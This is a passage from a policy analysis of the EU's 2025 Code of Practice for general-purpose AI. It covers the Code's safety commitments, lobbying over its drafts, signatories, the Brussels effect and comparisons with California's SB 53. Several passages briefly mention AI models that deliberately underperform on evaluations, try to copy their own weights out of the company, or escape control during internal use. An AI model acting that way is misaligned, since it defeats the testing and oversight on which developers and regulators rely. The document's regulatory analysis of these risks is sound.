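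Suppose, again with invented figures, that in such a year one prepared person could raise the chance of a good agreement by 5 percentage points. The agreement would cover 90% of frontier development, half of the developers would comply, and it would reduce risk five times as much as a regional law. The person's value in that year would be about 0.11, so the post would be worth more than either alternative if the chance of such a year were above roughly 9%. This applies only to the first few people, because a twentieth member adds very little once a competent team is ready.

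In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet propose that Britain and the EU form a bloc on AI risk management, using British expertise and the Code's procedures. They also draw a parallel with nuclear technology. At conferences such as the one in Geneva in 1955, governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power, which drew attention to safety and helped create an international forum during the Cold War. The parallel suggests that technical cooperation can continue even when political relations are bad. It is a weaker guide to how much effort AI diplomacy deserved in 2025, because governments backed those conferences, while the safety groups were still looking for a government to back them.

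Work on regional law may itself keep an international agreement possible. Chatham House called the Code a playbook for other decision-makers and urged the AI Office to share its lessons with the international network of safety institutes. In *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations went further and recommended that Europe promote the Code as a global safety baseline. CSIS identified four measures, including a safety framework, that recur in American and international rules for frontier developers, and called them an "emerging global baseline". The India summit in February 2026 held a session on the Code, where Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, explained how it works (Digital Watch, *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026).

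There is similar support in the United States for the idea that state laws prepare the way for a national one. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that similar laws in several large states should make a single federal regime easier to establish. OpenAI is not a neutral source, since it would benefit from one set of rules, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a draft federal bill in 2026 did adopt a transparency framework much like those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The safety community was divided over whether the bill was good enough.

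These examples make the groundwork argument plausible for countries that already have similar laws or want them. They give it much less support for an agreement with China, whose government does not need a European template to write its own rules and would have other reasons for accepting or refusing limits. If other governments copy the Code, or Congress copies SB 53, they will also copy the loose wording and small fines, so the value of the groundwork depends on what the texts require of developers.

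## July 2025: what the EU Code of Practice asks of frontier developers

The Code of Practice describes one way for a company to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, they must assess and reduce that risk, which includes running evaluations, securing the model, and tracking and reporting incidents.

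Lawmakers kept these articles broad so that new technology would not quickly make them obsolete. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, but they may need up to three years, as Torchio and Goodger explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025). The Code supplies it in the meantime.

Under Article 55, a company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing does not rule out enforcement, however, because under the Code's terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

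The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and confirmed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties for GPAI models took effect. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so nobody could enforce those duties for the first year. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

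The strictest part of the Code applies to few companies. Prović (2025) reports in *From Code to Compliance* that the drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind, while about 33 models already exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. Prović, who works at the AI Office, treats this as a mismatch, although one company can have several models above the threshold. The Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

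### From framework to incident report

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is a separate chapter that sets out the safety rules in ten commitments. A developer preparing a new model would start by writing or updating its safety framework. The framework must explain when the developer will run evaluations, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as capabilities grow, and when it expects to reach the next level of risk. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

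Companies had already promised in Seoul to write frameworks and explain changes to them. Under the Code, a regulator, the AI Office, also sees the full text. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and record any cases where they did not follow them. Each revision needs a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. That would address the silent revisions that Zhu found in the voluntary frameworks, at least for the AI Office.

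Next, the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

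The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide whether any of them is systemic. The Seoul promises left the choice of severe risks to each company, so the Code's fixed minimum list is new.

For each risk, the developer evaluates the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, using at least the techniques that a realistic attacker would have, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need enough computing power and time (20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations) and, where appropriate, access to a version with few safeguards. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Companies had also promised assessments in Seoul, but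 they had not accepted standards like these for how to carry them out.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it has set. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, for example, a company might put a model that speeds up an expert's work in one tier and a model that could guide a novice in the next. If the model has reached the expert tier, the company should already have described the novice tier and the safeguards it would need there. It must also leave a safety margin in case its evaluations missed something or its safeguards fail.

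The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risk again, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary. This closely follows the Seoul promise to stop when mitigations fail, but the Code makes it a condition for every signatory with a systemic-risk model.

Safeguards can include filtering training data, monitoring users' requests and the model's answers, or giving access only to vetted users at first. They must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. For security, the developer must plan for insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, and for outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That minimum does not include defence against a foreign intelligence service, but the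 developer must also plan for any other attackers it expects. Models weaker than one that anyone can download are exempt from the security commitment.

The Code's requirements for external testing go much further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies only agreed to explain what part outsiders play. Independent evaluators must test the model as well as the company's own staff doing so, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, or the company has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who publish their findings responsibly, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

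The developer must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The developer explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. It also includes the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can check its interpretation of the results. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one on time. It must generally send an update every six months for its most capable models. The Seoul commitments included none of this, but even under the Code a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

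Under the Code, developers must report serious incidents, which the Seoul commitments did not require. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

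The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas at Seoul they had promised to publish the frameworks themselves. Outsiders such as Stelling and colleagues could score the voluntary frameworks because companies had published them. Under the Code, the AI Office takes over most of that checking.

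### Who wrote the text

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety chapter. Bengio also led the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Unlike the summit pledges, the text came from researchers outside the companies, and companies that wanted changes had to persuade them.

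Around 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments could comment on the drafts. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first three to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. During the drafting, CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reported that civil society groups were pressing for stricter and more detailed duties, and that companies replied that these were unworkable or went beyond the Act.

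The companies had better access. Euronews (2025) reported on an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, said that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and seen the latest version when others could not. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works at The Future Society, so neither was neutral. But Torchio and Goodger also report that experts in the working groups noticed the process becoming less transparent around the third draft, and that the largest concessions came in the final months.

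Nemitz and Oueslati also explain that companies had leverage over the Code, which they did not write, because some officials had come to measure its success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore demand changes by threatening not to sign.

### What lobbying changed

Several papers filed in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, let readers compare what lobbyists requested with the results. In *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (Lobbyregister, 2025), the Future of Life Institute said it wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. Google's German subsidiary filed *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which objects to mandatory outside assessments in the second draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*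 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, both industry papers, make more detailed requests.

| Request | Made by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Require independent outside testing | Future of Life Institute | Required, with two exceptions |
| Make outside testing optional | Google; industry paper on third draft | Still required, with the same exceptions |
| Take harmful manipulation off the main risk list | Industry paper on third draft | Still on the list |
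| Drop early adequacy assessments of each model | Industry paper on third draft | Dropped |
| Drop a fixed share of engineering hours for safety work | Industry paper on second draft | Dropped |
| Drop six-monthly reviews of the framework | Industry paper on second draft | Yearly reviews, but six-monthly Model Reports for the most capable models |
| Stop requiring reports of near misses | Industry paper on third draft | Reported only as background to a serious incident |

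The early adequacy assessments were probably the most valuable thing safety advocates lost. According to the industry paper on the third draft, a developer would have had to send the AI Office its capability forecasts, expected risks and planned safeguards within four weeks of first notifying the Commission about a model, often before training had finished. The paper objected that a company would know too little at that stage to give an accurate picture. It suggested moving the useful parts into the framework and the Model Report, and the final text is very close to that suggestion. The AI Office still gets forecasts of when a company will reach the next risk tier, but not a separate assessment of each model during training.

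Whistleblower protection also became much weaker. Earlier drafts contained specific provisions, but the final Code mentions not retaliating against staff only as an example of a healthy risk culture. It otherwise relies on the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which Prović thinks would probably not cover employees in the United States. The three industry papers contain no request for this change, so it is unclear who obtained it.

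The number of commitments is a poor measure of what lobbying removed. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission, and the final chapter has ten, but the drafters merged several of them. Similarly, the third draft dropped the performance indicators Google had objected to but moved some of their content into the main text, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted.

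The requirement for outside testing is the best argument that safety work in Brussels was valuable. It survived even though Google and other companies opposed it in two successive drafts. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog sympathetic to industry, complained that lawmakers had explicitly rejected such a requirement when they negotiated the AI Act. If so, the experts put a requirement into the Code that supporters of stricter rules had failed to get into the Act.

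It is harder to say how much of this outside groups achieved. The requirement was already in the second draft, so the Future of Life Institute was defending it by mid-2025, and the experts writing the chapter may have needed little persuasion. They also had political support. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the Act were warning that the Commission might weaken the rules under American pressure. One more letter from a nonprofit may therefore have made little difference, whereas the people who wrote the chapter, or gave its drafters detailed legal and technical advice, had much more direct influence.

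### Who signed

Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign the Code, and it kept to that decision. It gave its reasons most clearly in a confidential lobby paper on the second draft, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In that paper, Meta called the text "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. Because Meta refused so early, later concessions on safety were unlikely to change its decision.

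Google signed despite concerns about copyright, the exposure of trade secrets and slower approvals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It also expressed strong reservations, as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported. xAI must now show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This makes no difference for severe risks, since only the safety chapter deals with them.

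Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, so the list has shrunk, but the large developers are all still on it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list. If they offer a model above the threshold in the EU, the Act applies to them as it does to Meta.

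Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted at least the safety chapter. Two of them, IBM and Mistral, had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and must now write one for the AI Office if they offer a systemic-risk model. Meta published a voluntary framework but declined to sign the Code. The Code does not always require companies to publish their frameworks, so METR's public lists cannot show whether Mistral has since written one.

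### Too heavy or too weak?

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, thought the final text was simpler and closer to the Act than earlier drafts, but still wanted clearer testing duties and much less paperwork (Bitkom, 2025). Other industry bodies singled out external risk assessments as burdensome. The industry paper on the third draft gives the fullest argument against them: the science of evaluation is young, there are few qualified evaluators, and Recital 114 of the Act allows a provider to choose between internal and external testing. The final Code partly addresses the shortage, because a company that cannot find an evaluator may go ahead without one if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The legal objection is stronger, because a company outside the Code could argue that good internal testing is enough, which would leave signatories with the heavier burden.

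Open-source developers had a different worry. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft, that the required list of risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers. The final chapter allows small companies to provide less detail in some reports and to ask the AI Office for help. But companies whose models are powerful enough to be covered are still expected to assess risks such as loss of control, which few organisations know how to measure.

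Other critics feared that the Code would change too little. Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that American companies' influence could produce a meaningless document that legitimised what they already did. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told companies in a press release quoted by IAPP that the Code was "aligned with their needs", which lent some support to this fear.

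The final text leaves much to the developer's judgement. The company sets its own risk tiers, chooses its safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code, if each justified its decision. The exemption for models that are no riskier than an earlier one also relies on the developer's assessment. A model released before July 2025 can count as the safe comparison without going through the Code's process. This loophole matters less for frontier models, because a new model loses the exemption if it does materially better than the old one on the relevant tests.

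Discretion is hard to avoid when nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable, and ministers had failed to set the shared thresholds they discussed in Seoul. The Code at least requires companies to give their reasons to an authority that can ask for more evidence. A more serious weakness is that the AI Office normally receives the detailed risk assessment only when the model goes on sale, although a model could be stolen or escape control while the company is still using it internally. Torchio and Goodger recommend that the next revision, due by 2027, require interim reports before release and restore the whistleblower protections.

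## 2025 and 2026: does the Brussels effect hold for frontier AI?

The AI Act covers companies that offer their models in the EU, but people can misuse a model from anywhere. Work on the Code would therefore be worth more if developers followed its rules in every market, or if other governments copied them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU could shape other countries' rules without international institutions or other governments' cooperation. That claim was attractive to people considering jobs in Brussels after the Paris summit, where governments had just failed to cooperate on safety.

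### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book, sets out what a jurisdiction needs before it can regulate the world alone. It must meet all five conditions:

- market size: a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to leave it
- regulatory capacity: institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them
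- strict standards: the political will to use that capacity for demanding rules
- inelastic targets: rules aimed at something that cannot move away, such as consumers, unlike capital
- non-divisibility: companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to take advantage of weaker rules elsewhere

Bradford says the last condition explains the most, because it separates the rules that companies apply everywhere from those they apply only in Europe. The reason for applying a rule everywhere is sometimes legal. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for every country. The reason can also be technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into a product's design, or economic, because separate versions would sacrifice economies of scale. A company may also worry about its reputation if it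 gives some customers less protection than it gives Europeans.

Bradford distinguishes the de facto effect, in which companies change their conduct, from the de jure effect, in which governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, since companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home. Governments may also borrow an EU text because it is detailed and available in many languages. When all the conditions hold, she expects the stricter regulator to prevail, even if other great powers disagree with it.

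### The forecast of 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the AI Act while lawmakers were still negotiating it. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread in both ways. They were most confident about uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as medical devices and software for hiring and managing workers.

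The Commission's original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the Brussels effect might still reach these models through their providers' customers, since a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model might demand by contract that the model meet EU requirements. They found it plausible that large companies would apply some duties worldwide if lawmakers imposed them directly on model providers, as the French presidency of the EU Council had proposed in May 2022. They also thought providers could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses of their models, as OpenAI already did for GPT-3 in decisions about credit, jobs and housing.

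Lawmakers did add the duties. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned about the gap in August 2021. The European Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Providers of the most capable models can also no longer avoid duties by forbidding certain uses in their terms, because the duties on systemic risk apply to the model itself.

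The most useful idea in Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast is that companies are more likely to sell one product worldwide if a rule would make them split it into two versions early in development, and more likely to sell separate versions if they can split it late. If a rule affects the training data, the company has to split early, then train and maintain two models. If the rule affects only a feature, the company can split late and cheaply, as Tesla did when it limited its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that companies facing high compliance costs might launch in other markets first.

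### How well the first four conditions fit

The EU has about 450 million consumers (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), and the large developers that signed the Code evidently wanted to keep selling to them. Market size therefore gives the EU real influence over products for the general public, but less over a model offered only to a few chosen organisations.

The EU's regulatory capacity is stronger in its legal powers than in its technical record. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure of the EU's expertise, noting that the draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. The outside researchers who wrote the Code's safety chapter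 knew the technology much better, but the AI Office needs similar expertise on its own staff to judge what developers send it.

The Code also meets the condition of strict standards, particularly because it requires independent testing. It does not have to be the strictest law in every respect, because any duty that other jurisdictions lack will affect a company operating worldwide. But the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to write frameworks and assess their models. Where the Code requires something they were already doing everywhere, they have nothing new to apply outside Europe.

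Inelasticity holds for the EU's users but only partly for developers. People in France will not move abroad to use a chatbot, and a company cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters if it still offers its model in the EU. But it can delay or withhold a model there. In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries but left out the EU until July. A year later, Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. These cases show that large developers will treat Europe separately when a rule is burdensome enough. Both disputes were mainly about data protection, though, so they are poor evidence that safety duties drive companies away.

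### What a developer can divide

A frontier developer normally serves every market with a model from the same training run. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, and frontier models now cost far more. No company is likely to pay for a second training run just to satisfy a European rule on training. Serving more customers with an existing model costs much less.

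The Code's duties on evaluation and security are almost as hard to limit to Europe. If testers find before a European launch that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, that finding applies everywhere the developer sells the model. Securing only the European copies would not protect the model either, because thieves could steal the same weights from a data centre in Texas. A company that takes these duties seriously will therefore also protect people outside the EU, even if no other government has adopted a similar rule.

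Safeguards added after testing are much easier to limit to one region. Developers can filter answers, monitor requests or check users' identities only there, because these safeguards operate outside the model and need no retraining. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that sorting customers by internet address would probably be cheap and legally sufficient. A developer can also obey the Code's rule on unacceptable risks by keeping a model out of the EU while selling it in America. This still leaves Europeans exposed to severe risks, because someone could use the American version to attack a European power grid.

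Release dates raise a similar problem. If a model goes on sale in the EU three months after its US release, the developer's Model Report may reach the AI Office too late to prevent harm. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly. If the Commission and the courts accept a broad version of that argument, developers would gain much less freedom by launching late in Europe.

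### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to chosen organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, published by The Decoder, reports that access went to a core group of 12 American technology companies and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test Mythos. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code, but Politico got no answer on whether the office had access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos and published its results.

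The Commission then sent officials to San Francisco to ask for access for European companies, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, but White House officials had recently rejected its plan to add several dozen, citing security concerns. In late May, Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the two sides began months of negotiations over the terms.

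In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept their preview, while ENISA was left without access. Washington later relaxed the restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) puts this three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. ENISA still did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1, and neither did the British institute, according to an unnamed source in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026).

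Anthropic restricted the model because of its abilities, and the American government then restricted it further, so the AI Act did not cause this delay. But the case exposes a gap in Bradford's theory, which assumes that a company wants to reach European consumers and decides for itself whether to split its product. Anthropic was not trying to reach the general public, so the EU's 450 million consumers gave it little leverage, and the company's home government decided who could use the model. The better a model is at cyberattacks, the more likely the American government is to treat it as a security asset, so the Brussels effect may be weakest for the models that safety contributors worry about most.

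The Commission's power to demand access to a model began on 2 August, five weeks before ENISA gained access to Mythos. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and there is no evidence that its new powers secured that access. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which enforces the Act. The British institute, which had grown out of the Bletchley summit, had tested Mythos months earlier without any comparable law. Technical skill and a good relationship with the developer did more to secure access than the EU's market power, at least until the American government intervened.

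### Have developers changed their practice worldwide?

Christoph writes that a developer's compliance team preparing its first Model Report can write a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also use. He argues that the EU can encourage the second option by making its evaluation and reporting standards clear, affordable and compatible with other countries' rules. He thinks this would work best in countries that import AI, since governments with their own AI industries may prefer domestic standards. His account of what could happen is sensible, but he does not say which option any developer chose.

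Outsiders cannot easily find out either. They can compare the public versions of a company's framework, but the Code requires the company to publish a summary at most, so they cannot tell whether it sent Brussels a different version. Twelve developers have a public framework, the same number as before the Code, so if the Code led others to write frameworks, those developers have kept them private.

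Changes in developers' public frameworks give mixed evidence of a Brussels effect. Harmful manipulation is a useful test because the Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess it, and many developers had left it out of their frameworks. Google DeepMind added it to its public framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code. This is consistent with a company aligning its global policy with EU rules, but DeepMind's researchers had studied manipulation for some time and may have wanted to add it anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its framework. It signed the Code a few months later and so agreed to assess manipulation, but it could do so in a document for the AI Office without changing its public framework.

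California's SB 53 makes the Code's influence even harder to isolate. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so any improvement in a public framework after that date could be due to either the Code or SB 53. If a developer copies an EU commitment into its public framework, California can fine it for breaking that commitment. A careful lawyer might therefore advise keeping detailed commitments out of the public framework and making them only to the EU.

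The EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech is an encouraging precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung recount that Google, Facebook and other large technology companies applied it worldwide. They think such coordination is easier when a few companies dominate a market, because none loses customers to a less careful rival. Frontier AI also has few leading companies. But moderators can apply one hate speech policy in every country without building anything new, whereas outside testing of a frontier model takes time that a competitor may use to launch first.

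Supporters of the Brussels effect also cite a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures by almost 3,000 companies, reported in The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, most commonly in the United States. Most companies in a sample this large use AI but don't train frontier models. An American company may also mention the Act only because it sells in Europe and has to obey it there. The analysis is good evidence that foreign companies are paying attention to the law, but it provides little evidence of what they do in other markets.

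### Did the American states copy the Code?

The Code and the state laws are similar enough to invite the idea that the states copied Brussels. METR's comparison of the laws helps to test it, especially when set beside the older Seoul promises:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | None set | 10^25 operations of training compute | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
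| Safety framework | Published | Full text sent to the AI Office | Published | Published, with more detail |
| Harmful manipulation | Company decides | Must be assessed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Independent testing | Company explains outsiders' role | Required, with exceptions | Company discloses outsiders' role | Same as SB 53 |
| First report of a serious incident | Not covered | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

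SB 53 lacks some of the Code's distinctive features, which suggests that California's legislators did not work from it. The law does not mandate outside testing or an assessment of manipulation, and its compute threshold differs from the Code's. The threshold, 10^26, matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On public frameworks and outsiders' role in testing, SB 53 is much closer to what companies promised in Seoul.

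Incident reporting is more likely to have been copied, since it appears in the Code and the state laws but not in the Seoul commitments. Legislators could have read the Code's third draft, which was public when California's working group reported in March 2025. But regulators in aviation and medicine have long required companies to report accidents, so Californians could have taken the idea from there instead. The reporting deadlines in the three texts also differ.

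Shared sources explain the similarities between the Code and the US state laws better than the Brussels effect does. Several developers had written safety frameworks before the EU's experts began drafting, and Senator Wiener had already required written safety protocols in SB 1047. The Code's experts and the American legislators both started from these earlier plans and turned parts of them into legal duties. California would probably have passed something like SB 53 even if the EU had never written a Code, so people who worked on the Code can claim little credit for SB 53.

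This is roughly what Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They thought other governments would copy parts of the AI Act, but that this was less likely in the United States than in China, which had borrowed from EU laws before. They expected the effect to be strongest in countries that trade heavily with the EU. The American states are therefore a hard test of the de jure effect, and a lack of copying there does not rule out copying elsewhere.

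### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI tried to bring the Code to California. On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom urging the state to bring its rules into line with "emerging global standards" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He noted that OpenAI had just announced it would sign the Code, which he said contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

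He argued that California should accept the Code or a federal safety agreement in place of its own requirements. National bodies could run tests that a state could not, he said, because some required sensitive information and expertise in national security. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them.

OpenAI's proposal only partly fits Bradford's theory. The company had accepted EU rules and was lobbying for them at home. But Bradford describes companies asking governments to adopt similar rules, whereas OpenAI wanted California to accept a signature of the Code in place of compliance with the state's own rules. A voluntary agreement with a federal agency would also have been enough, so a developer could have satisfied California without accepting the Code. In its post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) put national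 standards first and attributed the emerging global ones to American leadership.

Critics thought OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid state regulation. The blog post *The Safe Harbor Trap* called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", and Fortune (2026) recalled that the company had been pushing for fewer state requirements. The letter supports this view, particularly its suggestion that signing the Code should be enough, with no mention of whether the developer then followed it. SB 53 became law seven weeks after the letter and applies to developers whether or not they have signed the Code.

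The letter supports the de facto argument a little. OpenAI considered the two sets of rules similar enough for one to stand in for the other, so it would probably save money by using much of the same testing for both. In that case, a change to the Code could affect the evidence that Californian officials receive, even though their legislature had not copied the EU text.

### The Omnibus and pressure from Washington

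In Bradford's theory, the Brussels effect requires political will as well as a large market, and by 2026 the EU had given companies reason to doubt its resolve. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products begin in August 2028. A company that had spent money to comply early would have been better off waiting, and may therefore wait longer before preparing for the next deadline.

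In their 2022 forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about high-risk systems, but the delay means nobody can properly test that part before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the duties for GPAI models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule a week later. This matters more for severe risks than the delay does, because these are the duties that apply to frontier developers. The EU had retreated on much of the AI Act but kept the part most relevant to safety contributors.

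American pressure began well before the Omnibus, including Vance's speech in Paris and the US Mission's letter against the Code. The Brussels Times adds that political hostility encouraged American companies to resist EU digital rules generally. Some went to court. Others complied at the lowest possible cost by changing only their European services, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect.

It is unclear how far this pressure has weakened enforcement of the GPAI duties. The Commission kept its powers but could still use them timidly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, so they evidently did not take it for granted. If developers expect weak enforcement in Europe, they will have little reason to apply the same rules elsewhere.

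### A California effect?

Bradford's theory builds on the California effect, an older idea that strict Californian standards spread to other states because companies prefer one product for the whole American market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Californian AI rules might similarly influence federal regulation. They were cautious about an earlier example, a 2018 law requiring some companies to tell Californians when they were talking to a bot. Commentators had expected the law to spread, but nobody had published an evaluation of whether it did.

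The evidence for a California effect on frontier AI is already better than the evidence for a Brussels effect. METR describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as quite similar to California's SB 53, with some tougher requirements, such as Illinois's audits. The draft federal bill of 2026 used a similar transparency framework. These texts share thresholds and definitions that the EU does not use, so American legislators were following California more than Brussels.

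California is also better placed than the EU to regulate what happens inside AI companies, since many leading developers have their headquarters there. SB 53 protects employees in the state who report dangerous conduct, and the EU's whistleblower directive probably does not cover them. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The EU has more trouble regulating internal use, because most of its leverage comes from companies wanting to sell in Europe.

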